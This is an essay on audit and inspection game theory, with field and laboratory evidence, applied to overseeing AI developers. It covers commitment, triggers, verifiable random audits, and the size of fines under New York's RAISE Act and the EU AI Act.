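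Secret triggers also make honest developers too cautious, like the banks. Suppose a deep audit costs a compliant developer 5 in staff time. The developer is considering a harmless research project worth 2 that would use computing power in an unusual pattern. If it thinks the pattern has a 50% chance of triggering an audit, the expected cost is 2.5, so it drops the project. It would have gone ahead if the auditor had said it was only interested in much larger jobs. An auditor can limit this damage by publishing safe harbours, which are activities that never count as a trigger, provided a violation can't be disguised as one of them.

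Developers can also work out secret triggers over time. Each time an alert leads to a deep audit, the developer learns something about what caused it from the auditors' questions, and a large developer can combine what it learns across dozens of projects. The auditor can replace its triggers, but it rarely knows how quickly developers have worked out the old ones. It is safer to set the random floor as if developers already knew every trigger that has led to an audit.

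## Whether the auditor will carry out the audits it announced

Developers must decide whether to believe the announced audit probability. If the auditor in the running example promises deep audits with probability 0.26 and all 100 developers comply, its 26 audits per period find nothing, so it is tempted to skip them. A developer that expects the auditor to skip them will violate. Announcing a higher probability doesn't help, because a promise of 40 fruitless audits is even harder to believe than a promise of 26.

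### A tax office that decides afterwards

Reinganum and Wilde's announced cutoff required the tax office to carry out the audits it had announced. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) study an office that can't commit to audits in advance. They call announcements that an office would later want to abandon "empty threats". In their model, the taxpayer files first, and the office then decides whether an audit is worth the money.

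Suppose 100 taxpayers report their incomes to a tax office, and half of them have high incomes and owe 10 more in tax than the rest. An audit costs the office 10 and always detects a false report. A taxpayer caught lying pays the missing 10 and a fine of 40, and the office counts both as revenue. High earners no longer gain by lying once the chance of an audit after a low report reaches 10/50, or 0.2. Audits cover their cost, on average, when at least one in five low reports is false.

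| | Office must keep its announcement | Office decides after returns arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit after a low report | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| False returns | 0 | 12.5 |
| Audits | 10 | 12.5 |
| Extra tax and fines collected | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of audits | 100 | 125 |
| Net revenue | 400 | 375 |

The office is worse off when it can decide later whether to audit. It does more audits, because false returns add to the number of low reports, and it ends up with less money.

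Raising the cost of an audit unexpectedly makes this worse. If each audit costs 20, the office will audit only if at least two in five low reports are false. About 33 taxpayers then lie, and the number of audits rises to almost 17.

Graetz and colleagues also consider taxpayers who report honestly whatever the odds of an audit. If half of the high-income taxpayers are honest in this way, the other 25 lie twice as often and the number of false returns stays at 12.5. But if only ten taxpayers would ever lie, all ten do, and the office never audits because only one low report in six is false, too few for audits to recover their cost. A cost-conscious auditor facing mostly honest developers could leave the few dishonest ones unaudited for the same reason.

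An office that could change its plan after seeing the returns would not keep to the announced cutoff. In the earlier example, the office promised to audit the 40 honest returns below $50,000 and ignore the 60 at exactly $50,000, most of them false. Once the returns are in, an audit below the cutoff brings in nothing, while an audit at the cutoff would bring in $2,500 on average. The office would therefore switch, and taxpayers who foresaw this would no longer all report $50,000. Graetz and colleagues describe a related model with a continuous range of incomes, in which the auditor cannot commit to a plan. In at least one equilibrium, the chance of an audit falls as reported income rises, and everybody underreports, though the rich do so by less.

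### Giving oneself a reason to audit

A party that can't promise to audit can sometimes give itself a reason to audit later. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studies the best contract between a buyer and a supplier when only the supplier knows its production costs and may claim high costs when they are low. Khalil finds that the buyer should order more from a supplier claiming high costs than it would if it knew the costs were high.

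Suppose a unit costs the supplier either 1 or 2 to make, the buyer pays the claimed cost, and a supplier caught lying gets only its true cost and pays a penalty of 40. On an order of 10 units, lying gains the supplier 10, and catching the lie is worth 50 to the buyer. If an audit costs 5, the buyer is willing to audit when at least 10% of high-cost claims are false. On an order of 15 units, catching a lie is worth 55, so 9% is enough. The larger order also makes lying more tempting, so the audit probability has to rise from 0.20 to 0.27. This is why audits are more frequent in Khalil's model without commitment than with it. Some lying also remains without commitment, which the buyer would eliminate if it could commit to an audit probability.

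A contract that legally required the audits might not solve the problem. Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, points out that it is hard to check whether someone has kept to an audit probability below one. The auditor could also save money by doing each audit less thoroughly. In the running example, if the auditor keeps to an audit probability of 0.25 but lets its detection probability fall from 0.8 to 0.4, violators make an average profit of 5.

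### Inspectors paid for what they catch

Another obvious remedy is to reward the auditor for finding violations. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, analyze the effects of such rewards when an overseer can count the violations found but can't see how hard the auditor works or how many people offend.

Suppose the gains of 100 developers are spread evenly between 0 and 50, and a developer that gets caught keeps its gain but pays a fine of 50.

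| Chance of detection | Violators | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 |

The first and last rows look the same to the overseer, and the inspector prefers the first because it takes less work. Beyond a detection chance of 0.5, extra effort reduces the number of catches, so no reward based on catches, however large, can get the inspector to go past that point, and half of the developers keep violating. Doubling the fine doesn't help in this example, because catches then peak at a detection chance of 0.25, which again leaves 50 violators. With some other distributions of gains, a higher fine can lead to more violations.

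Some inspectors also dislike violations for their own sake, and a bounty affects them differently. The next table uses the same developers. The inspector's effort per developer equals the square of the detection rate, so detecting every violation would take an effort of 1. The second inspector loses 1.5 from each violation.

| Bounty per catch | Violators, indifferent inspector | Violators, inspector who minds |
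|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 1 | 75 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 45 |

A bounty for each finding gets an indifferent inspector to work. But a committed inspector already deters so many developers that the only way to catch more violators is to slacken and let more developers violate the rules. People often go into AI auditing because they worry about what developers might do, so paying them per finding could well backfire.

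It is better for the overseer to find out the violation rate some other way. Buechel and Muehlheusser mention German states that introduced state-wide school tests, so the authorities no longer had to rely on the grades that schools award. Similarly, a second body could audit a small random sample of AI developers, so the overseer would not have to rely on the auditor's findings.

Audits don't deter cheating if the inspectee can bribe the auditor. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, and that even very stiff sanctions for fraud don't make such an auditor worth using. They use this result to argue for independent external auditors.

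### Patience, delegation and earmarked money

An auditor that expects to operate for years has a reason to carry out audits that find nothing, because they discourage developers from cheating later. This is the idea behind Andreozzi's result that a forward-looking inspector can do as well as one who commits. How patient the inspector must be depends on how soon anyone would notice that the audits had stopped.

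Suppose the auditor of 100 developers stops its 26 audits per period. The developers notice after k periods, and from then on one in ten violates, as in the basic game. Let H be the harm from an undetected violation and δ the auditor's discount factor. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if

H ≥ 2.6 / δ^k.

With δ = 0.9, the auditor will carry out the audits it announced only if an undetected violation does at least 2.9 times as much harm as an audit costs, assuming developers notice skipped audits after one period. The multiple rises to 6 if they take eight periods to notice and to 21 if they take twenty. A serious safety violation may do even 21 times as much harm. The greater danger is an auditor whose managers think only as far as the next budget, because their δ is much lower.

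Andreozzi's inspector also faces a population of short-sighted offenders, so the result may not carry over to a few large AI developers. They can plan ahead as well as the auditor can, and one of them might accept some losses to find out whether the audits will continue.

The government could instead delegate the decision to someone with different incentives. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can get the full benefit of commitment by putting a manager in charge of audit policy and giving that manager a simple incentive scheme based only on publicly observable totals. The government would do worse if it kept the decision and tied itself to the same totals.

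Delegation can help, as in a version of the tax example where the manager's pay depends on revenue minus only a tenth of what the audits cost. An audit is then worthwhile for the manager when one low report in fifty is false, so only about one taxpayer lies instead of 12.5. Net revenue is 398, almost the 400 that a binding promise would bring. This works only if the government doesn't overrule the manager when the audits keep finding nothing.

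A fixed budget has a similar effect if the auditor can't spend it on anything else, because skipping an audit then saves nothing. But an office that can move staff to other duties, as Graetz and colleagues say the US tax agency can, still gives up other work with each audit. An earmarked budget also has to be large enough. In their earlier work on limited budgets, Graetz and colleagues found that a shortage of audits generally leads everyone who might lie to do so. If the office in the tax example had money for nine audits instead of ten, it couldn't reach a probability of 0.2 even if everyone were honest. All 50 high-income taxpayers would then report low incomes, and each would face a 9% chance of an audit. Evasion rises this suddenly because taxpayers in the model can only tell the truth or lie outright. When incomes vary continuously, a tighter budget raises evasion more gradually.

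### A lottery that others can check

These arrangements change what the auditor wants. A verifiable lottery would instead expose an auditor that broke its word. This matters because a skipped random audit otherwise leaves no trace. An auditor that promises to audit each of five developers with probability 0.25 per quarter should do five audits a year on average. Suppose it quietly lowers the probability to 0.15, which makes a violation worth 4, and does three audits in a year. An auditor that kept its promise would do three or fewer in 23% of years, so the low count wouldn't prove that this one had broken its promise.

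Maschler's roulette wheel assumed that both sides could verify the odds. A modern auditor could get the same effect with standard cryptography:

1. Before the quarter starts, the auditor publishes the list of developers and the audit probability for each. It also picks a secret number and publishes a fingerprint of it, which is a code that doesn't reveal the number but would no longer match if the auditor changed it.
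2. A public random number that nobody controls, such as the result of a national lottery, then becomes available.
3. A published formula combines the two numbers and determines whom the auditor must visit. Developers can't work out the result, because they don't know the secret number.
4. After the quarter, the auditor reveals the secret number. Anyone can check it against the fingerprint, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the audits that took place.

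The auditor fixed its own number before the public number existed, so it can't keep redrawing until it gets a convenient result. If it refuses to reveal its number, everyone should treat the refusal as a broken promise.

The auditor still knows the result in advance and could leak it. To prevent this, a third party could hold the secret number and tell the auditor only on the day. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) gives an outsider a larger role in a model where the principal can't commit to an audit frequency. The inspected party reports to a mediator, who picks a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so the mediator can control how much the principal learns before deciding whether to audit.

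A verified draw shows only that an audit was due. The developer can confirm that the auditors came, but that doesn't show whether they looked properly. To check that, a second team would have to repeat some of the audits or plant violations for the auditors to find.

### Alarms and the decision to act on them

An auditor that follows triggers will find it easier to carry out the audits it announced. Suppose the auditor in the running example can't commit but has the trigger that fires for half of violators and 5% of compliant developers. It is willing to follow up alerts once one in ten is genuine, which requires only 1.1% of developers to violate, compared with 10% in the basic game. The auditor does about 2.7 audits per period instead of 25.

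Other people may also know that the auditor received an alert and has to decide whether to investigate. A cloud provider that reported the suspicious computing use, for example, can ask what the auditor did next. But investigating one named developer amounts to an accusation, so a powerful developer or a friendly government may press the auditor to drop the matter.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, shows how serious this can be. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. Although this trigger is strong on paper, no state had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update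 on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any state requested the treaty's formal investigation of alleged use. OPCW staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as the OPCW (2025) told its Executive Council that October.

The states had plenty of reason to request a challenge inspection in Syria. A gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. Two years later, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory". In May 2026, AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that dozens of undeclared munitions had been found, including aerial bombs and rockets.

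Although the count of challenge inspections is zero, the OPCW has responded to some suspicions by other means. Over the past decade it sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. Member states seem to have preferred these to a formal challenge. A challenge inspection might not have found the Syrian munitions either. Even in the 2026 search, which the Syrian authorities backed, inspectors depended on their hosts. According to the OPCW (2026), a visit to a military base with undeclared items had to wait from 2025 until January 2026 because nobody could guarantee the team's safety.

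The Syrian finds make it hard to believe that states went unchallenged because the threat of a challenge kept them honest, at least in the case of the state that most needed deterring. States have also neglected the preparations that would make the threat credible. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had given the OPCW no information on radio frequencies its teams could use.

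The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar power, the special inspection, which lets it ask for access beyond its routine visits. In the two well-known cases, the inspection went ahead only where the government wanted it. In 1992 Romania's new government invited the agency to examine nuclear work done under the old regime. In 1993 the agency asked to see two sites in North Korea, which had something to hide. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

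A state that demands a challenge inspection bears the diplomatic burden alone and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, but every member benefits if they find a violation. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for another to make the demand. Random selection avoids this problem because no state has to accuse another. Under the same chemical treaty, the OPCW uses a weighted lottery to choose many ordinary chemical plants for routine inspection.

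An AI auditor could reduce the pressure by having alerts trigger deep audits automatically unless it publishes its reasons for declining. If it follows up only some alerts, it should choose them by a verifiable random draw. Auditing other developers at random would also help, because the public could no longer infer from a visit that the auditor suspected something.

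## What field and laboratory tests show

An auditor may deter less than the models predict even if it keeps every promise, because real inspectees misjudge the odds and look for ways around the checks. Field studies have tested an inspector's choices of whom to visit and when. Laboratory games have tested the claim that heavier penalties change how often inspectors inspect but not how often people break the rules.

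### Random inspections in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested random inspections with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. The regulator can order a plant to close and have its water and electricity cut off. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants with a high potential to pollute. Officials continued to choose which plants to inspect, but half the plants also got extra inspections by lottery. According to the working-paper version (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), each plant in this half got one extra visit in the first quarter of each year and had a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter.

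New teams carried out the extra visits, but the same officials decided how to respond to the results. According to the article's *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), nobody told those officials which reports came from plants in the lottery. At the end, independent surveyors measured pollution at all the plants that were still open and willing to take part.

| | Officials' inspections only | Random inspections added |
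|---|---|---|
| Inspections per plant per year | 1.40 | 3.24 |
| Plants inspected less than once a year | 44% | 8% |
| Plants the regulator found above five times a legal limit, first year | 33 | 35 |
| Plants it found above ten times a limit, first year | 12 | 10 |
| Pollution readings within the limit, final survey | 61% | about 65% |

On the extra visits, inspectors found about twice as many plants above the legal limits, but hardly any more of the extreme polluters. Compliance rose by 3.6 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time. Average pollution did not fall measurably, because the plants that cleaned up had mostly been just above the limit.

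The way officials used penalties explains much of this. In 87% of cases, they inspected a plant once and took no further action. They mostly reserved closure for plants that exceeded a limit at least fivefold. Over two years, the lottery added only about 0.04 closure orders per plant, an increase that could be due to chance. A typical closure lasted 24 days, so the added risk came to roughly one day of closure per plant. Installing pollution-control equipment cost about $17,000.

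The formula for the deterrence threshold uses the detection probability d on the assumption that violators who are caught also pay the penalty. A Gujarat plant polluting at twice the limit could expect inspectors to find the violation and officials to let it pass. Its effective d was close to zero, so no inspection rate would have been high enough to deter it.

The plants also noticed only part of the increase in inspections. Nobody told them about the new inspection rate, and when surveyed about 2010, plants in the lottery recalled only 0.71 more inspections than the others did, though the true difference averaged 1.84 a year. Shortly before the final survey, the regulator also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their emission limits. The letter had no measurable effect, but it didn't mention the odds of an inspection, so it did not test inspector leadership.

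### Why officials did better than a lottery

The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way of choosing them, so it did not compare random inspections with an equal number of chosen ones. The random visits also came after officials had picked the targets they most wanted. To separate the effects of the two changes, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. Using this model, they estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

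One reason is that dirty plants face heavier penalties, so the threat of an inspection affects them more. Another is that the model assumes equipment removes a fixed share of a plant's pollution. Equipment that halves emissions removes five tonnes from a plant emitting ten but only one from a plant emitting two. Officials took advantage of this by targeting the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which could get ten inspections a year, while half of the plants got fewer than one.

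The final survey gives more direct evidence that officials knew which plants to inspect. The regulator never saw the survey's readings, but among plants outside the lottery, those the survey found above five times the limit got about 0.67 more inspections over the following year than compliant ones. The average was 1.39 inspections. The pattern remained after Duflo and colleagues accounted for the regulator's own recent measurements, so officials must also have been using other signs, perhaps complaints or what they knew of the plant's managers.

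The random visits also checked the officials' judgement, just as a minimum rate of random audits checks a trigger. They showed that officials were missing few extreme polluters but about half of the ordinary violators. Whether that is a good record depends on how much of the harm comes from the extreme polluters.

Despite the threefold advantage, Duflo and colleagues conclude that the regulator's information about pollution was poor. Their simulations suggest that poor information is not a good reason to choose inspections by lottery. They gave a simulated regulator 900 plants and about 1.5 inspections per plant, and varied how much of the difference in pollution between plants it could observe.

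When the regulator could observe only 15% of the variation, the best policy was to concentrate inspections heavily on the few plants that looked worst, but when it could observe 60%, the best policy spread them more widely. With a weak signal, a plant is likely to be dirty enough for the threat of a penalty to work only if its reading is extreme. With a good signal, a moderately high reading is enough, and the regulator can also reach plants that could clean up cheaply. However, the simulated plants can't make themselves look cleaner than they are, whereas a developer that can avoid a trigger would gain from concentrated inspections.

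Better information should therefore help an inspector more than extra visits to random targets. A second experiment, run at the same time in many of the same plants, made private environmental auditors answer more to the regulator and less to the plants they audited. According to Duflo and colleagues, this made the auditors' reports more truthful and cut pollution by 0.19 standard deviations. The estimated cut from doubling inspections was 0.11 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Oddly, plants that got both changes showed no such improvement.

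Evidence from other settings supports this. *Informed Enforcement* finds that China's introduction of air pollution monitors led officials to enforce the rules more against local firms, choose their targets better and reduce pollution overall. For US workplace safety, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* uses machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. It estimates that inspectors could avert 66% more injuries at inspected sites for the same money. That estimate also comes from a simulation, in an early version of the paper.

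### Fish vendors who learned the timetable

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when this overfished species reproduces. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) tested ways of enforcing the ban in street markets in 2015. Vendors move between markets in a fixed weekly pattern, for example selling in one neighbourhood on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. A group of vendors that moves together is called a circuit.

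A lottery assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspection by the national fisheries service. In 39 of them, inspectors kept to a regular timetable, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine, and in the other 44 the day varied from week to week. Separately, 34 circuits got two visits a week and 49 got one. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. To measure violations, trained shoppers posing as customers made about 900 visits to stalls during the month and tried to buy hake.

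| Type of inspection | Effect on the share of stalls selling hake, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 | −22 to +10 |
| Unpredictable | −19.2 | −38 to −1 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 | −26 to +12 |
| Once a week | −16.2 | −34 to +1 |

These effects are in addition to a 36-point fall over the same period in circuits without inspections. The ranges are too wide to tell exactly how much unpredictable visits achieve, but the trial shows that they work better than predictable ones, since a gap that large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time. The evidence that inspectors did harm by coming too often is much weaker, because a gap as large as the one between one visit a week and two would arise by chance 28% of the time.

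Vendors inspected on a regular timetable could sell at the market where the inspectors never came. In the second half of the month, hake sales were 9 points lower among vendors inspected on varying days than among those who had the same number of visits on a regular timetable. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake at markets and on weekdays without inspections, and more likely to close the stall where inspectors had been coming. This comparison within vendors is weaker evidence than the main trial, because the fisheries service chose which market in each circuit to visit.

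The other response was to make inspections less effective. Some vendors kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it only to customers who asked. Others laid fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. That was still illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer it.

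In the inspected circuits, 7.2% of vendors passed hake off as frozen and 3.2% sold it hidden from view. In uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from any inspected circuit, no vendors did either. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding it or passing it off as frozen, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were. The inspections cut visible sales by 17.8 percentage points but total sales by only about 13, and the drop in total sales could be due to chance. Counting only openly displayed fish would therefore have overstated the inspections' success.

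Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the pattern with a model in which vendors learn from each visit that visits are common, which discourages selling, but also learn how inspectors search, which makes evasion more effective. In the running example, suppose developers learned enough from repeated deep audits to cut the detection probability from 0.8 to 0.4. The deterrence threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, so an auditor that had doubled its audits would be no better off.

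In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulation, frequent visits deter better than infrequent ones at first, then worse for a while as vendors learn, and then better again once vendors in both groups have learned all they can. The trial lasted only a month, so it can't show whether the last stage occurs. The researchers also did not specify their tests of learning in advance, which makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

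A separate campaign asking shoppers not to buy hake in September reduced sales by about 13 percentage points. Vendors exposed only to the campaign did not start hiding or "freezing" fish, because they had no reason to conceal hake from customers who didn't want it. The Chilean government later chose to expand the campaign, which was almost as cost-effective as inspections and much simpler to run.

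### Cleaner air on the days that count

A published timetable can distort behaviour in whole cities as well as at market stalls. The EPA judges US counties by readings of fine particles in the air, and many monitoring sites take a reading only every sixth day, on dates the EPA publishes a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images, which cover every day, to compare monitored days with the days in between.

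Across 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain unless people were responding to the monitoring schedule. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to respond to it. There was no gap at sites with daily monitoring, or at sites that measured other pollutants on the same six-day cycle but faced no legal limit. Where a monitor had closed down, the gap disappeared.

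The gap averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and it disappeared when recent pollution had been well below the limit. If ground readings showed the same gap as the satellite data, a county with 16 micrograms on unmonitored days would record just under 15 on monitored ones.

Local governments seem to have been part of the response. They face penalties if their counties fail air quality standards and, unlike most factories, they follow the readings closely. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to do so on a monitored day. The warnings can explain only part of the gap, since the timetable influenced about 100 of the more than 6,000 issued.

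When a monitor closed, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and hardly changed on the others. So the timetable had caused some reductions, but only on one day in six, which is the window dressing that Varas and colleagues describe.

More frequent monitoring seems to have helped here, unlike in Chile. Sites that took readings every third day showed a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although Zou still found a response at such sites when they were far from any daily monitor. The results probably differ because of what people can learn from repeated inspections. Chilean inspectors who rarely opened the cooler became easier to fool with each visit, while an air sampler measures whatever passes through its filter, however often people have seen it work. Inspectors should therefore close the loopholes in a check before doing it more often.

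According to EPA figures from 1993, a daily monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run, and one on the six-day schedule cost about $21,000. A secret random schedule would avoid the problem of predictable monitoring days without adding readings, but the EPA had chosen a fixed cycle partly because random dates are harder to administer.

### Choosing whom and choosing when

The Gujarat results seem to favour discretion and the Chile results seem to favour chance, but the experiments randomized different things. In Gujarat, the lottery decided which plants got extra visits. In Chile, it decided whether visits to a circuit followed a regular timetable, and inspectors checked every fish stall in each market they visited.

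When inspectors choose targets at random, they ignore what they know about them. This was a serious drawback in Gujarat, where officials knew a lot about their targets. Choosing dates at random withholds information from the inspectee and usually only inconveniences the inspector. The Chilean fisheries service, for example, had to keep its inspectors on call for longer.

An inspector can therefore use evidence to set each target's audit probability and a lottery to pick the dates, as in the rule that combines triggers with a random floor. Neither experiment tested this combination, and the evidence for its parts comes from two countries and two very different kinds of violation, so predictions about how they would work together rest on theory.

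An inspector's choice of whom to visit can also become predictable. A Chilean vendor at an unvisited market and a Gujarat plant that officials consider clean enough both know that inspectors are busy elsewhere. The Gujarat regulator could tolerate this because it was mainly concerned with extreme pollution, which plants apparently found hard to hide. Where violators can learn to look clean, the Chilean result is the better guide, and the inspector needs to maintain a minimum rate of random visits.

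### Penalties in the laboratory

None of these field studies tests the basic game's oddest prediction, that heavier penalties reduce inspections but not violations. Rauhut tested this in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), a laboratory experiment in which some participants could steal money and others could pay to inspect them. Heavier punishment reduced inspections, as predicted, but also reduced stealing. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), Rauhut and Junker attribute the fall in stealing to people's limited ability to think through what the other side will do.

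Mistakes can produce the same result. Cason and Gangadharan used a model of mistakes to explain their findings on record-based rules, and a similar one works for the basic game. Suppose each side chooses the better option more often as its advantage grows, but never always. If an option is better by x, a player picks it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−x/s)),

where a larger s means more mistakes. Let s be 10 for the developer and 1 for the auditor, each in its own units, and raise the penalty L from 40 to 90 as before.

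| | Audit probability | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes, L = 40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| No mistakes, L = 90 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Some mistakes, L = 40 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Some mistakes, L = 90 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

When the model allows for mistakes, the heavier penalty reduces both audits and violations, as it does in the laboratory. The auditor becomes only gradually less willing to audit as violations fall, so it no longer cuts audits enough to bring violations back to their old rate.

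Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) compared fines with rewards in *Encouraging Compliance*. In theory, a bonus for people found compliant in an inspection should increase violations, because it makes inspecting honest people more expensive. In the running example, a bonus that costs the auditor 1 would raise the equilibrium violation rate from 0.10 to 0.18. In the laboratory, fines deterred violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. Border and Sobel's refunds for honest taxpayers avoid the predicted increase in violations because the tax collector in their model has committed to its audits.

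So the claim that penalties have no effect seems too strong as a description of how people behave, but the warning that inspectors will relax when penalties rise has held up. Participants in these experiments play for small sums and have no advisers, which limits how much the results can tell us about companies.

### Large inspectees with good advice

The field experiments also studied small businesses. Most of the Gujarat plants had less than about $1 million of capital, and the Chilean vendors earned around $100 a week. A large company differs from both in how fast it learns, how much its inspector knows about it and how it chooses when to evade.

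The vendors needed several visits to discover what inspectors would overlook. A large company can read the inspector's manual and rehearse before its first audit, so an inspector would gain little by visiting rarely to slow down learning. The advantage of unpredictable dates should last longer, because expertise doesn't help anyone predict a fair draw that stays secret.

The threefold advantage of choosing targets may shrink when there are few to choose from. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for more than 20,000 plants and couldn't know most of them well. An inspector with five companies can read every report and would probably visit each company regularly anyway. The inspector would still have to choose what to examine among the thousands of records and projects each company may have. The Gujarat result would support making that choice based on evidence rather than at random, unless the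 company controlled the evidence.

American counties may be the closest match to a well-advised company in these studies, since their governments have lawyers, technical staff and much to lose. They evaded selectively. Pollution dipped on monitored days mainly when a county risked failing, and strategic warnings were more common in states that had previously contested the EPA's decisions. A company might likewise comply for years and evade only when a particular result mattered a great deal, so its average record would look reassuring.

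Zou compares the pattern to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from the way the car was being driven and reduced pollution until the test ended. Volkswagen did not need to know test dates in advance, so surprise visits would not have helped if inspectors had run the same recognizable test.

Experiments on the scale of those in Gujarat and Chile are impossible with a handful of large companies. Even with 960 plants, a rise of 3.6 percentage points in compliance was hard to distinguish from chance. With five companies, the compliance rate would move by 20 points if just one changed its behaviour.

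## What the models imply for audits of AI developers

There are too few large AI developers for a field trial, so anyone designing audits for them has to run the models with realistic values. The gain from a violation and the quality of an audit are still guesses, but the maximum fine is now public because New York, Illinois and the European Union have each written one into law.

### A million-dollar fine

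New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If a developer breaks its own framework, the civil penalty is capped at $1 million the first time and at $3 million each time after that (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

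Suppose a developer gains $100 million by skipping a promised safety test and releasing its model a month early, and would lose $1 million if caught. By the formula from the basic game, the overall chance of detection must reach g / (g + L) to deter it, which is 100/101, or just over 99%. A deep audit that finds four in five violations would fall short of that even if the auditor came every time.

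Even the 99% figure overstates the fine's deterrent effect, because the formula assumes that a caught developer forfeits its gain. A month's lead over rivals is hard to give back, and if the developer keeps it, a fine smaller than the gain cannot deter at any detection rate.

| Maximum fine | Detection needed if the developer forfeits $100 million | Detection needed if it keeps the $100 million |
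|---|---|---|
| $1 million (New York, first violation) | 99% | cannot deter |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 97% | cannot deter |
| $10 million (New York's original figure for a first violation) | 91% | cannot deter |
| $600 million (EU, for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion) | 14% | 17% |

The third row comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, which reports that lawmakers cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. The cut hardly matters for a gain of this size, since the original fine was also far too small to deter a violation.

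At the running example's rates, where one violator in five gets caught, a $1 million fine deters only gains of up to $250,000. If an audit is certain and finds 80% of violations, the same fine deters gains of up to $4 million. That might be enough to deter late paperwork or a missing report.

The EU figure is so much larger because it rises with the company's turnover. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and keep the fine proportionate. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum in the table, the detection rate needed for deterrence would rise from 14% to 63%, even if the company also forfeited its gain.

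### What else a caught developer loses

If only one violator in five gets caught, deterring a violation that gains $100 million requires a total penalty of $400 million on top of the lost gain. New York's fine covers 0.25% of that. The rest would have to come from customers, investors, insurers, courts or other regulators.

For a company worth $400 billion, a 0.1% fall in value would be a large enough penalty. If the auditor came every year and found 80% of violations, the total penalty would need to be only $25 million, and a single cancelled contract might cost the company more than that.

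These losses depend on people hearing about the violation and caring. A lawsuit by New York's attorney general would be public, but under the act, the state's public-records law does not cover incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal use. Illinois has a similar law, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body there has an explicit right to see unredacted audit reports. An auditor could find a skipped test without the developer's customers learning about it. The $400 million is also hard to predict. If executives think customers won't care, they will act as though L were $1 million.

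Delay is a more dependable penalty because it takes away what the developer was trying to gain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases, before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. If each month of delay costs the developer $100 million, five months would cancel the gain and impose the other $400 million. But the Commission could hardly use this power against a developer that skipped a test on a model nobody thinks is dangerous, and the power would have no effect on a model that the company used only internally.

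Covering up a violation can increase the penalty. To hide a skipped test, a developer may also have to publish a false summary of the results and give a false account of its compliance. If a New York court counted the skipped test and the two false statements as three violations, the maximum penalty would be $7 million, and the detection rate needed for deterrence would still be 93%.

### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

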